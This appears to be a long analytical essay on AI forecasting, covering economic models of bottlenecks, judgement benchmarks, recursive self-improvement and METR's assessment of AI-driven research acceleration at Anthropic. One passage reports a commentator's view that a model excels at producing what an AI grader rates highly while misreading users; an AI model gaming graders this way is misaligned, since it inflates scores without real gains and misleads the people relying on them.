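The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may change it. Suppose a human expert chooses experiments that succeed one time in five. An AI chooses worse, succeeding one time in twenty, but runs each experiment at a tenth of the cost. Each success then costs 60% less with the AI. Cheap attempts can make up for poor judgement in this way when experiments are small, but not when each one occupies a large computing cluster for a month.

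### Weak links and O-rings

Economists call two kinds of work complements if more of one is worth little without more of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. A standard formula covers the whole range between these extremes:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{\rho}+\tfrac12B^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the amounts of two kinds of work, *Y* is output, and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Suppose AI multiplies *A* by 100 while *B* stays the same.

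| Elasticity *σ* | Output when *A* rises 100-fold | Output if *A* rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 10× | No limit |
| 2 | 30× | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5× | No limit |

Whether *σ* is below 1 therefore matters more than how fast *A* grows. If it is below 1, the scarce kind of work limits how high output can go, however much of the other kind AI supplies, while at 1 or above output has no such limit.

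Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this reasoning to automation. They build on William Baumol's observation that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending, while the products of fast-improving industries become cheap. If tasks are complements, automated tasks become so cheap that they make up only a small share of GDP, and growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Growth is held back only while such tasks remain. If machines can do everything, including research, the same kind of model allows growth to accelerate without limit.

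Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) concerns quality rather than quantity. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together, so one bad part can ruin it, as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a team does nine of a project's ten tasks correctly 99% of the time but the tenth only 50% of the time, the whole project comes out right 46% of the time. Perfecting the nine good tasks would raise this to just 50%, while bringing the tenth up to 99% would raise it to 90%.

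Improving the weak task also helps more when the others are done well. Raising its success rate from 50% to 60% adds 3.9 percentage points to the project's success rate if the other nine succeed 90% of the time, and 9.1 points if they succeed 99% of the time. As AI improves, employers have more reason to put skilled people on whatever it still does badly. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that workers who hand some tasks to a machine have more time for the rest and can do them better, so partial automation can raise wages in the paper's model.

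These models apply only if the lagging task is necessary and nothing else can compensate for it. Kremer's version also requires that mistakes go uncorrected. If a reviewer catches and fixes 90% of the failures at the weak task, its effective success rate rises from 50% to 95%, and the project succeeds 87% of the time, but the project now needs the reviewer's time. For a forecast, the weak link must also last. An ability that catches up in 18 months delays the milestone by at most 18 months, even if the work cannot proceed without it.

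Economists' models therefore make premise 4 doubtful for transformative AI, which involves factories, hospitals and courts, where AI barely touches many tasks. The models are less informative about a single AI company. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no clear bottleneck when it investigated Anthropic in November 2026, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

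### Tests of judgement

Judgement is probably the lagging ability that matters most to AI companies, since somebody has to decide which experiments deserve scarce computing power. When Kinniment and colleagues released METR's longer task suite in November 2026, they also reported results on tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

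Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 perform "borderline above the bar" at designing them, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true, because a design can just meet a minimum standard without being something METR would want to use. Calling the evaluations "borderline-useful" therefore overstates the result, since none was useful and the best were only close to acceptable.

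If METR had counted only useful designs, the count would have been zero and shown no progress, but on the researchers' rating scale, models improved noticeably within a year. Two verbal grades cannot give a doubling time, but they are evidence that this ability is not standing still.

Models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset, which it had already included among the five tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which contains 560 short texts that each take a position, on topics such as decision theory and the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated each argument using a detailed rubric. A model rates the same arguments, and its score depends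 on how closely its ratings match the experts' ratings.

Rating arguments avoids the problem that nobody knows the right answers to the underlying questions, but it makes the test depend on the raters' taste. Cooper rated nearly every argument, and other researchers independently rated some. Between four and six people each rated about 50 arguments and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. The raters agreed with each other much more than with the models' ratings, which suggests that they share a standard that models have not learned, but does not show that the standard is correct.

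Cooper and colleagues' index combines LMCA, weighted at 60%, with two other tests weighted at 20% each. One checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for example whether it gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal model would score only about 85 on LMCA, so the ceiling for the index is about 91.

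The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, but the best models were still well short of a perfect score on the other two tests. The decision-theory questions have definite answers, while LMCA relies on expert opinion. So even within philosophy, models have come closest to a perfect score on the questions that are easiest to mark.

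Kirgis and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

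Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be hard to please when an agent takes their question in a different direction. But the results fit the O-ring model, since the agents handled the part that capability curves measure and the research still failed as a whole. OpenAI's experience is similar. TechRadar reports that the company's agents have cut the time researchers need to try out experimental tools from several days to one, but struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments.

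Agents also lag at noticing what matters in everyday work. ShellBench, a benchmark that drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents, gives a model personal tasks in a setting full of emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. The leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs.

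Agents made some mistakes that few people would make. They overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5% of the time and recommended duplicate or wrong bill payments 40.3% of the time. About a tenth of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. An employer or a parent would not consider an afternoon plan mostly successful if it left the child at school, even if the rest was well organised.

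Some of these failures come from the software around the model. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one software environment and 38.1% in another. Companies may therefore be able to remove part of the lag without training a better model.

### Scoring intelligence part by part

Judgement is only one of the abilities that could hold AI back. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to list all of them. They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their test on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from decades of test results. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points of the total score, and score models with questions adapted from human tests.

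| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

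The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. At the same rate, it would reach 100 in early 2029. But three of the ten abilities showed no improvement between the two models. If they stayed where they were and the other seven became perfect, the total would stop at 77. The straight-line projection therefore holds only if these three start to improve as the others approach their maximum scores.

How the scores are combined matters as much as the scores themselves. Adding them treats abilities as substitutes, so ten points of mathematics can offset ten missing points of memory. Multiplying them, as in Kremer's model, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because each scores zero on at least one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use addition, but they compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, which suggests multiplication. Neither rule is right for every job,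 because long-term memory is essential for a project manager but not for a translator's assistant.

The units are also a problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that AI researchers have no scale on which each unit is the same improvement, the way each degree Celsius is the same change in temperature. Going from 4 to 10 in mathematics and from 0 to 6 in hearing both add six points, but there is no evidence that these gains are equal. The profile of strengths and weaknesses is therefore more useful to a forecaster than the total.

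Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so the 2025 scores do not describe current systems. The score of zero for storing memories may have lasted longer than the other low scores, because in July 2026 leading models still did not learn from playing a board game repeatedly. Developers partly make up for this by letting models read very long texts or search saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "contortions" because they hide a missing ability without supplying it. A workaround might still be good enough for an employer.

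### Two explanations for the lag

Forecasters with short timelines tend to assume that lagging abilities will improve along the same kind of curve as coding, a few years behind. Their best example is computer use, which was far behind software in METR's 2025 comparison but improving about as fast. On this view, judgement will follow the same path, and premise 4 adds a fixed delay to their timelines.

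Sceptics suspect that these abilities lag because developers have no fast way to check them. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's attempts, and a program can test thousands of pieces of code in an hour. A research group may need a year to learn whether a new direction was a good one, and even then its members may disagree about why. If this is the cause, more training on code and mathematics will widen the gap.

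The record since 2024 gives the sceptics some support. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) found that reasoning models had improved most on complex problems with easily checked answers. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25% in less than a year. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted. METR's staff concluded in early 2026 that agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong where they could easily try many approaches and measure progress as they went.

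Naam observes, though, that machine-scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. Researchers therefore have plenty of curves for checkable work and almost none for the rest, and could easily mistake a lack of measurements for a lack of progress.

The few measurements of uncheckable work show improvement. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 with no sign of levelling off, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start saturating LMCA around August 2027. METR's grades for evaluation design also rose within a year. OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at communication than at writing inference and serving code, the reverse of what one would expect if success depended only on how easily work can be checked. Some of that difference may arise because the AI classifier that judges success accepts a plausible memo more readily than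 a faulty program.

Work that is hard to check can also become easier to check. Cooper and colleagues had one model write new arguments and another rate them, after showing the second model a few examples rated by experts. Its ratings were fairly accurate. A developer could use a grader like this to train models on philosophy much as it trains them on code. Fast feedback would then depend on collecting enough expert ratings, which is expensive but possible.

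However, a grader is useful only to the extent that its ratings match what people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user asked for, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression of one model, but if it is right, training against AI graders can raise scores for judgement more than it improves judgement itself.

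Both explanations predict that lagging abilities will improve, so a rising score alone is not enough to choose between them. They differ on whether the gap stays constant. To measure it, researchers could test old and new models on a checkable ability and on an uncheckable one that no developer has trained for. For each ability, they would record when models first matched a typical professional and when they first matched a leading expert.

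Suppose models matched the typical mathematician in January 2025 and the leading one in January 2026. If they match a typical research manager's judgement in January 2027 and a leading one's in January 2028, judgement is two years behind mathematics at both levels and is on the same curve. If they do not match the leading manager until January 2030, the lag has doubled to four years, and the missing-feedback explanation becomes much more plausible. This comparison only requires ranking people by skill within each field, so it does not need a common scale for mathematics and judgement.

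A second test would track an ability after someone builds the first good grader for it. If lack of feedback was the obstacle, that ability should suddenly improve faster than similar ones that still have no grader. ShellBench and LMCA could both provide such a test if researchers keep some of the tasks and ratings secret and check that users also notice any improvement.

Nobody has yet run either comparison over several generations of models. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. This uncertainty matters much more for a Superhuman AI Researcher than for an Automated Coder, whose work can mostly be checked.

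## AI speeding up AI research

Coding and research ability matter more to timelines than other component capabilities because progress in them can speed up progress in every capability, including their own. A model that writes training code faster or chooses better experiments helps its developer improve the next model in every area, whereas better hacking does little for the next model's mathematics. AI that is good at research could also work on the abilities in which it lags, including judgement.

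Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, a feedback loop forecasters call recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* uses the term only for AI that designs and builds its successor without human help, but the loop starts much earlier, as soon as AI saves researchers a noticeable amount of time.

### When the loop sustains itself

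Better AI lets a company do more research each month, which can in turn improve its AI. But each gain takes more research than the last, because researchers use up the easier ideas first. The feedback loop sustains itself only if the amount of research grows faster than the amount each gain requires.

Suppose that each doubling of AI ability, measured for example in effective compute, multiplies the amount of research a company does per month by *m*, and that the next doubling takes *d* times as much research as the last one. If the latest doubling took a time *Tₙ*, the next one takes

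$$T_{n+1}=T_n\times\frac{d}{m}$$

Doublings get shorter if *m* is greater than *d* and longer if *m* is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before.

| Effect of each doubling on monthly research | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it (*m* = 2) | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 37 months |
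| Raises it by 20% (*m* = 1.2) | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 | 98 months |
| None (*m* = 1) | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | 158 months |

In the top row, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. That is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the process before then. In the middle row, AI cuts the time for five doublings from 13 years to about eight, but progress still slows down. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI has sped up its research a lot even if the loop is far from self-sustaining.

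Progress can also speed up without a self-sustaining loop. Suppose that during the first doubling, AI raises monthly research by 20%, and the company hires people and buys chips that raise it by another 40%. Together they multiply research by 1.68, more than the 1.5 needed to keep the doubling time at 12 months, so the next doubling takes 10.7 months. This speedup lasts only as long as the company can keep increasing its spending.

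Nobody knows *m* or *d* with any precision. The best evidence comes from inside the companies, where researchers can compare the pace of progress before and after they began to rely on AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They wanted to know whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any increase came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, the history of its gains in training efficiency, staff numbers, computing power used in each area of training, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered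 too sensitive.

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of what Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, reports that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and comparing their slopes.

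METR's series includes three models that the public had not seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training the first, codenamed Model 2, in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the same result differently, saying that Anthropic's models gained as much in the past year as in the previous two.

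The unreleased models make a considerable difference. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, and 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi concedes that, based on the released models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace.

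Luisa Rodriguez says on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly always got a figure close to two. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. There was some disagreement within the team. thezvi notes that METR had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes its result somewhat more believable.

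METR is confident that training compute did not cause the faster progress, because it found that growth in compute had not sped up. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but steady growth in compute was already part of the earlier trend and doesn't explain the acceleration.

This makes the result more striking, because all of the acceleration must then come from somewhere else. One estimate splits annual capability growth into 0.30 units from software and 0.27 from computing power, for a total of 0.57. Growth 1.9 times as fast would be 1.08 units a year. If computing power still contributed 0.27, software must have contributed 0.81, or 2.7 times as much as before. Across METR's range, software would have to improve between 1.6 and 4.8 times as fast. The split may not hold for Anthropic, but the calculation shows why METR thought a large acceleration unlikely before it saw the data.

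METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The acceleration is the 0.9 by which the new rate exceeds the old one, so AI's contribution alone would bring the rate to

$$1+0.8\times0.9=1.72$$

or about 1.7 times its earlier level. The other 20% would bring it to 1.18 times that level with no extra help from AI. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives 1.6, so on METR's figures Anthropic is moving about 1.6 times as fast as it would if AI had never become more useful than it was before October 2025. That is noticeably less than a doubling. If the true acceleration were 1.3 and AI's share still 80%, AI's contribution would bring the rate to only 1.24 times the earlier level.

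The published case that AI caused the acceleration rests partly on timing. Rodriguez points out that scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR also interviewed researchers who said that AI had sped up work in their own areas a lot, in one case by letting people try ten ideas at once to see which worked. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. New data, more hiring or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they explain why it lasted.

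Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview supports this caution. When Anthropic released the model in spring 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said the people involved had confirmed that they had no significant help from AI. If that is right, AI's share of the acceleration must have risen from very little to most of it within about a year.

### What readers have to take on trust

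Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

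Readers can see the AECI chart, some quotations from staff and METR's conclusions, but not most of the reasoning behind the 80%, the analysis of possible bottlenecks or a detailed description of the data. dprkay (2026) notes in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform* that one Anthropic researcher quoted in the report favoured a cause other than AI, and that Anthropic had blacked out what that cause was.

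Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, but without those details the public has to trust METR on the most important number in the report.

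There are some reasons to trust METR. NDTV reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic, by contrast, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of fast progress may appeal to investors. Full publication would not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to combine them.

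### A jump instead of a steeper slope

Toby Ord argues that the AECI scores fit a different explanation. The Mythos models came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time gain. Rodriguez reports that once Ord allows for such a jump, the remaining slope is only about 1.4 times the old one.

The jump needed is fairly modest. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, and a slope 1.4 times the old one would give about 21. A single gain of eight points, roughly six months of progress at the old rate, would make up the difference.

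This matters for forecasts because a jump does not repeat by itself. If the slope is now 1.9 times as steep, the next year will bring 1.9 years of progress at the old rate. If much of last year's gain was a jump from an unusually large training run, the next year will bring 1.4 years of progress at the old rate, unless Anthropic finds the money and chips for another such run.

METR's analysis makes a jump with no change of slope hard to believe. But dprkay, who had Claude redraw the chart in several ways, found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos raises that multiple to 1.69. dprkay thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate. The refits are informal and use only a handful of noisy points, and they mainly show that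 many different explanations fit the chart.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This describes METR's position fairly, but skeptical readers cannot examine that evidence. METR's statement about training compute is relevant to the objection, but it leaves a puzzle. As dprkay points out, if Mythos was on the existing trend for computing power, the smaller models released around the same time must have been well below it.

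### Catching up with rivals

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' progress instead of its own past. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests that it may be the gain from large-scale training in reasoning, arriving a year after OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. The two speedups were about the same size, so each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because they were not yet good enough.

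Epoch AI's public scores show the same thing. Claude models rose from 130 points in June 2024 to about 150 in November 2025, or 14 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 21 points a year. The second rate is 1.5 times the first, although the error in the last score alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.9. Over the same two years, the best score from any company rose at a nearly constant rate.

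METR accepts that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it may be overestimating the acceleration. Rodriguez says that Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the objection against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced that the result was right.

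A company that catches up by copying known methods should slow down when it reaches the front. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the public index in June 2026, and the three models Anthropic trained after that raised METR's estimate. This is some evidence against simple copying, but much weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's version, since a better training method could keep the pace high for years, as it did at OpenAI.

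METR's explanation fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI's researchers also use agents very heavily, yet on its internal version of the ECI, its models have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as the industry has since late 2024. If agents nearly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, they should produce a larger speedup than that at OpenAI, which has similar tools. The simplest explanation is that something specific to Anthropic accounts for much of the difference, though Anthropic may instead use AI better, or OpenAI's index may capture less of the gain.

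### Rising inputs

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute Anthropic's faster research progress to rising inputs. If they are right, the acceleration need not mean that AI has begun to improve itself.

Inputs that have grown at the same rate since before October 2025 cannot explain the change. METR has ruled out a change in the growth of training compute, but research has other inputs, such as staff. dprkay counts two researchers who mention hiring among the 11 METR quotes. One calls it the biggest factor, and the other calls it one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities grows by 50 to 100% a year, and adds that new experts take a long time to train.

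Higher spending on AI agents fits both sides of this dispute. If Anthropic runs ten times as many copies of Claude on research as it did a year ago, the extra progress comes from AI, as METR believes, but also from much higher spending. A flat budget would help separate the two explanations, because gains from better models should continue while gains from running more copies should stop. METR examined Anthropic's spending on agents over time, so it may have evidence on this, but the public cannot use it.

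### Unreliable self-reports

Anthropic's staff give far higher figures than any chart shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Its randomised trial in 2025 had already found developers who believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Yet METR's main findings in November list interviews and surveys as consistent with a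 doubling. Answers of 12 times are consistent with a doubling, but they would also be consistent with almost any other speed-up.

Estimates of how much AI helps people work depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median reported increase of three times in respondents' speed, but only 1.4 to two times in the value of their work. People use AI partly for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated an increase in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and two times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

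Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of fourfold productivity would mean. Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely.

Records of code don't rely on opinion, but they have their own faults. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, under every standard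 economic model he tried.

Estimates of how much AI coding speeds up research depend on how much of the extra code is useful. Suppose coding is half of research, the other half stays the same, and the two combine with an elasticity of substitution of one. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If half the new code is padding, the useful increase is only fourfold, and output doubles. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with him.

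Even an accurate figure for individuals would not establish how fast the company is progressing. If staff really did 12 times as much work and software progress rose 2.7-fold, each doubling of work would have raised progress by about a third. Returns could diminish this steeply when everyone is waiting for the same computing cluster.

| Estimate | Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR, AECI with unreleased models | Slope since October 2025 against the slope before | 1.9× (1.5–2.8) |
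| METR, overall judgement | October 2026 against March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2× (1.3–3) |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Without the newest internal models | 1.7× |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | At least 1.5× |
| dprkay | AECI slope after a jump with Mythos | 1.63–1.69× |
| Ord | AECI slope after a jump with Mythos | 1.4× |
| Public ECI, Claude models | November 2025 to June 2026 against the 17 months before | 1.5× |
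| OpenAI's internal ECI | Since August 2025, against the industry since late 2024 | 1.2× |

All of these figures imply that Anthropic is progressing faster than before, and most of the disagreement is over where the speedup falls between about 1.4 and two times. They all rely on benchmarks or on estimates informed by benchmarks, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. METR says one reason it may be overestimating the acceleration is that AECI focuses on checkable tasks, and it is less sure how much broader, vaguer work has sped up. The index can also miss progress. Rodriguez reports that Claude's mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations.

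### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also measures automation directly by rating how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share rose from almost nothing in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so the ratings are hardly independent.

A quarter of the work is too little to explain METR's result by itself. If Claude did that quarter instantly and didn't help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.33 times. Most of the benefit would have to come from AI helping people with the other three-quarters, which matches what Anthropic's staff told METR. According to McCandlish, METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

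Anthropic has set a threshold for AI that makes two years of progress possible in one. In its August risk report, the company concluded that AI had significantly sped up research but had not yet doubled its pace (Benzinga, 2026). It lowered its confidence in that conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. That is below two, but no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what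 it expects of its next models.

A threshold of this kind measures how much AI helps, but not whether the loop sustains itself. A self-sustaining loop would eventually bend the AECI line upwards, whereas METR's two straight lines describe a single increase in pace followed by a year at the new rate. A company would see this pattern if AI had raised its research output once, but also in the first year of a loop only slightly above the threshold.

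Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. METR's figures from two months later are compatible with that conclusion, because AI can make progress 1.7 times as fast even when each gain adds less research than the next one requires, but they make it less secure. METR saw hints that some growth rates had recently risen further, and found no shortage of ideas, data or computing power likely to stop progress within 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks.

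## Turning a curve into a date

To get a date from a capability curve, a forecaster needs to know the best model's current level, how fast the measure is growing, and what level corresponds to the milestone. Evaluators can estimate the first two, but the third remains a guess until the milestone arrives. Premise 5 is that this guess can be good enough to give a useful date.

### How far a straight line goes

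Suppose an Automated Coder has to complete tasks that take a person a year, or 2,000 working hours, 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours in spring 2026, so the number of doublings still needed was

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{3.1}\approx 9.3$$

The table uses April 2026 as its starting point and also includes thresholds of one month and three years. Its doubling times are METR's figure for models since 2024 on the original suite (3.6 months), the pace many forecasters now assume (four months) and the long-run trend (seven months).

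| Task length required at 80% success | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 5.8 | January 2028 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | February 2029 | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | July 2029 | December 2029 | August 2032 |

None of the nine dates falls in 2027. At METR's shortest published doubling time, 89 days, the time horizon reaches a year of work in mid-2028. To reach it by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double about every nine weeks. Forecasters who name 2027 therefore have to assume that the doubling time will shrink, set a much lower threshold, or use something other than time horizons.

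An error in the threshold changes the date less than one might expect. If the threshold is too low by a factor of ten, the date slips by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months per doubling. But an error in the growth rate affects every doubling before the threshold, so lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date for tasks that take a year of work by 28 months.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast went wrong in this second way. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's guesses about how much computation human-level AI needs still look sensible, but that her forecast date now seems about twenty years too late. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than forecasters had assumed. Nobody can confirm Cotra's guesses about computation until human-level AI exists.

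The threshold also depends on whose working time defines a year of work. Naam puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks at 16 minutes. A year of work is 12.9 doublings from there, so at four months per doubling the horizon would reach it in early 2031. A forecaster can defend setting the threshold in METR's hours or in the hours of experienced staff, but has to measure the starting point in the same hours.

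### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company instead of extending a straight line. Its central quantity is effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. If a company uses 10 times as much computing power and its algorithms get twice as much out of each operation, it has 20 times the effective compute.

In each run, computing power and research staff grow along set paths, while AI takes over more of the coding, which speeds up software improvement. An Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. AI's research taste then improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, at which point the AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). How long this second stage takes depends on how good AI's taste already is, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows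 the company.

The model has 33 parameters. Each forecaster gives a range for each one, and the program runs many times with different values drawn from those ranges. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

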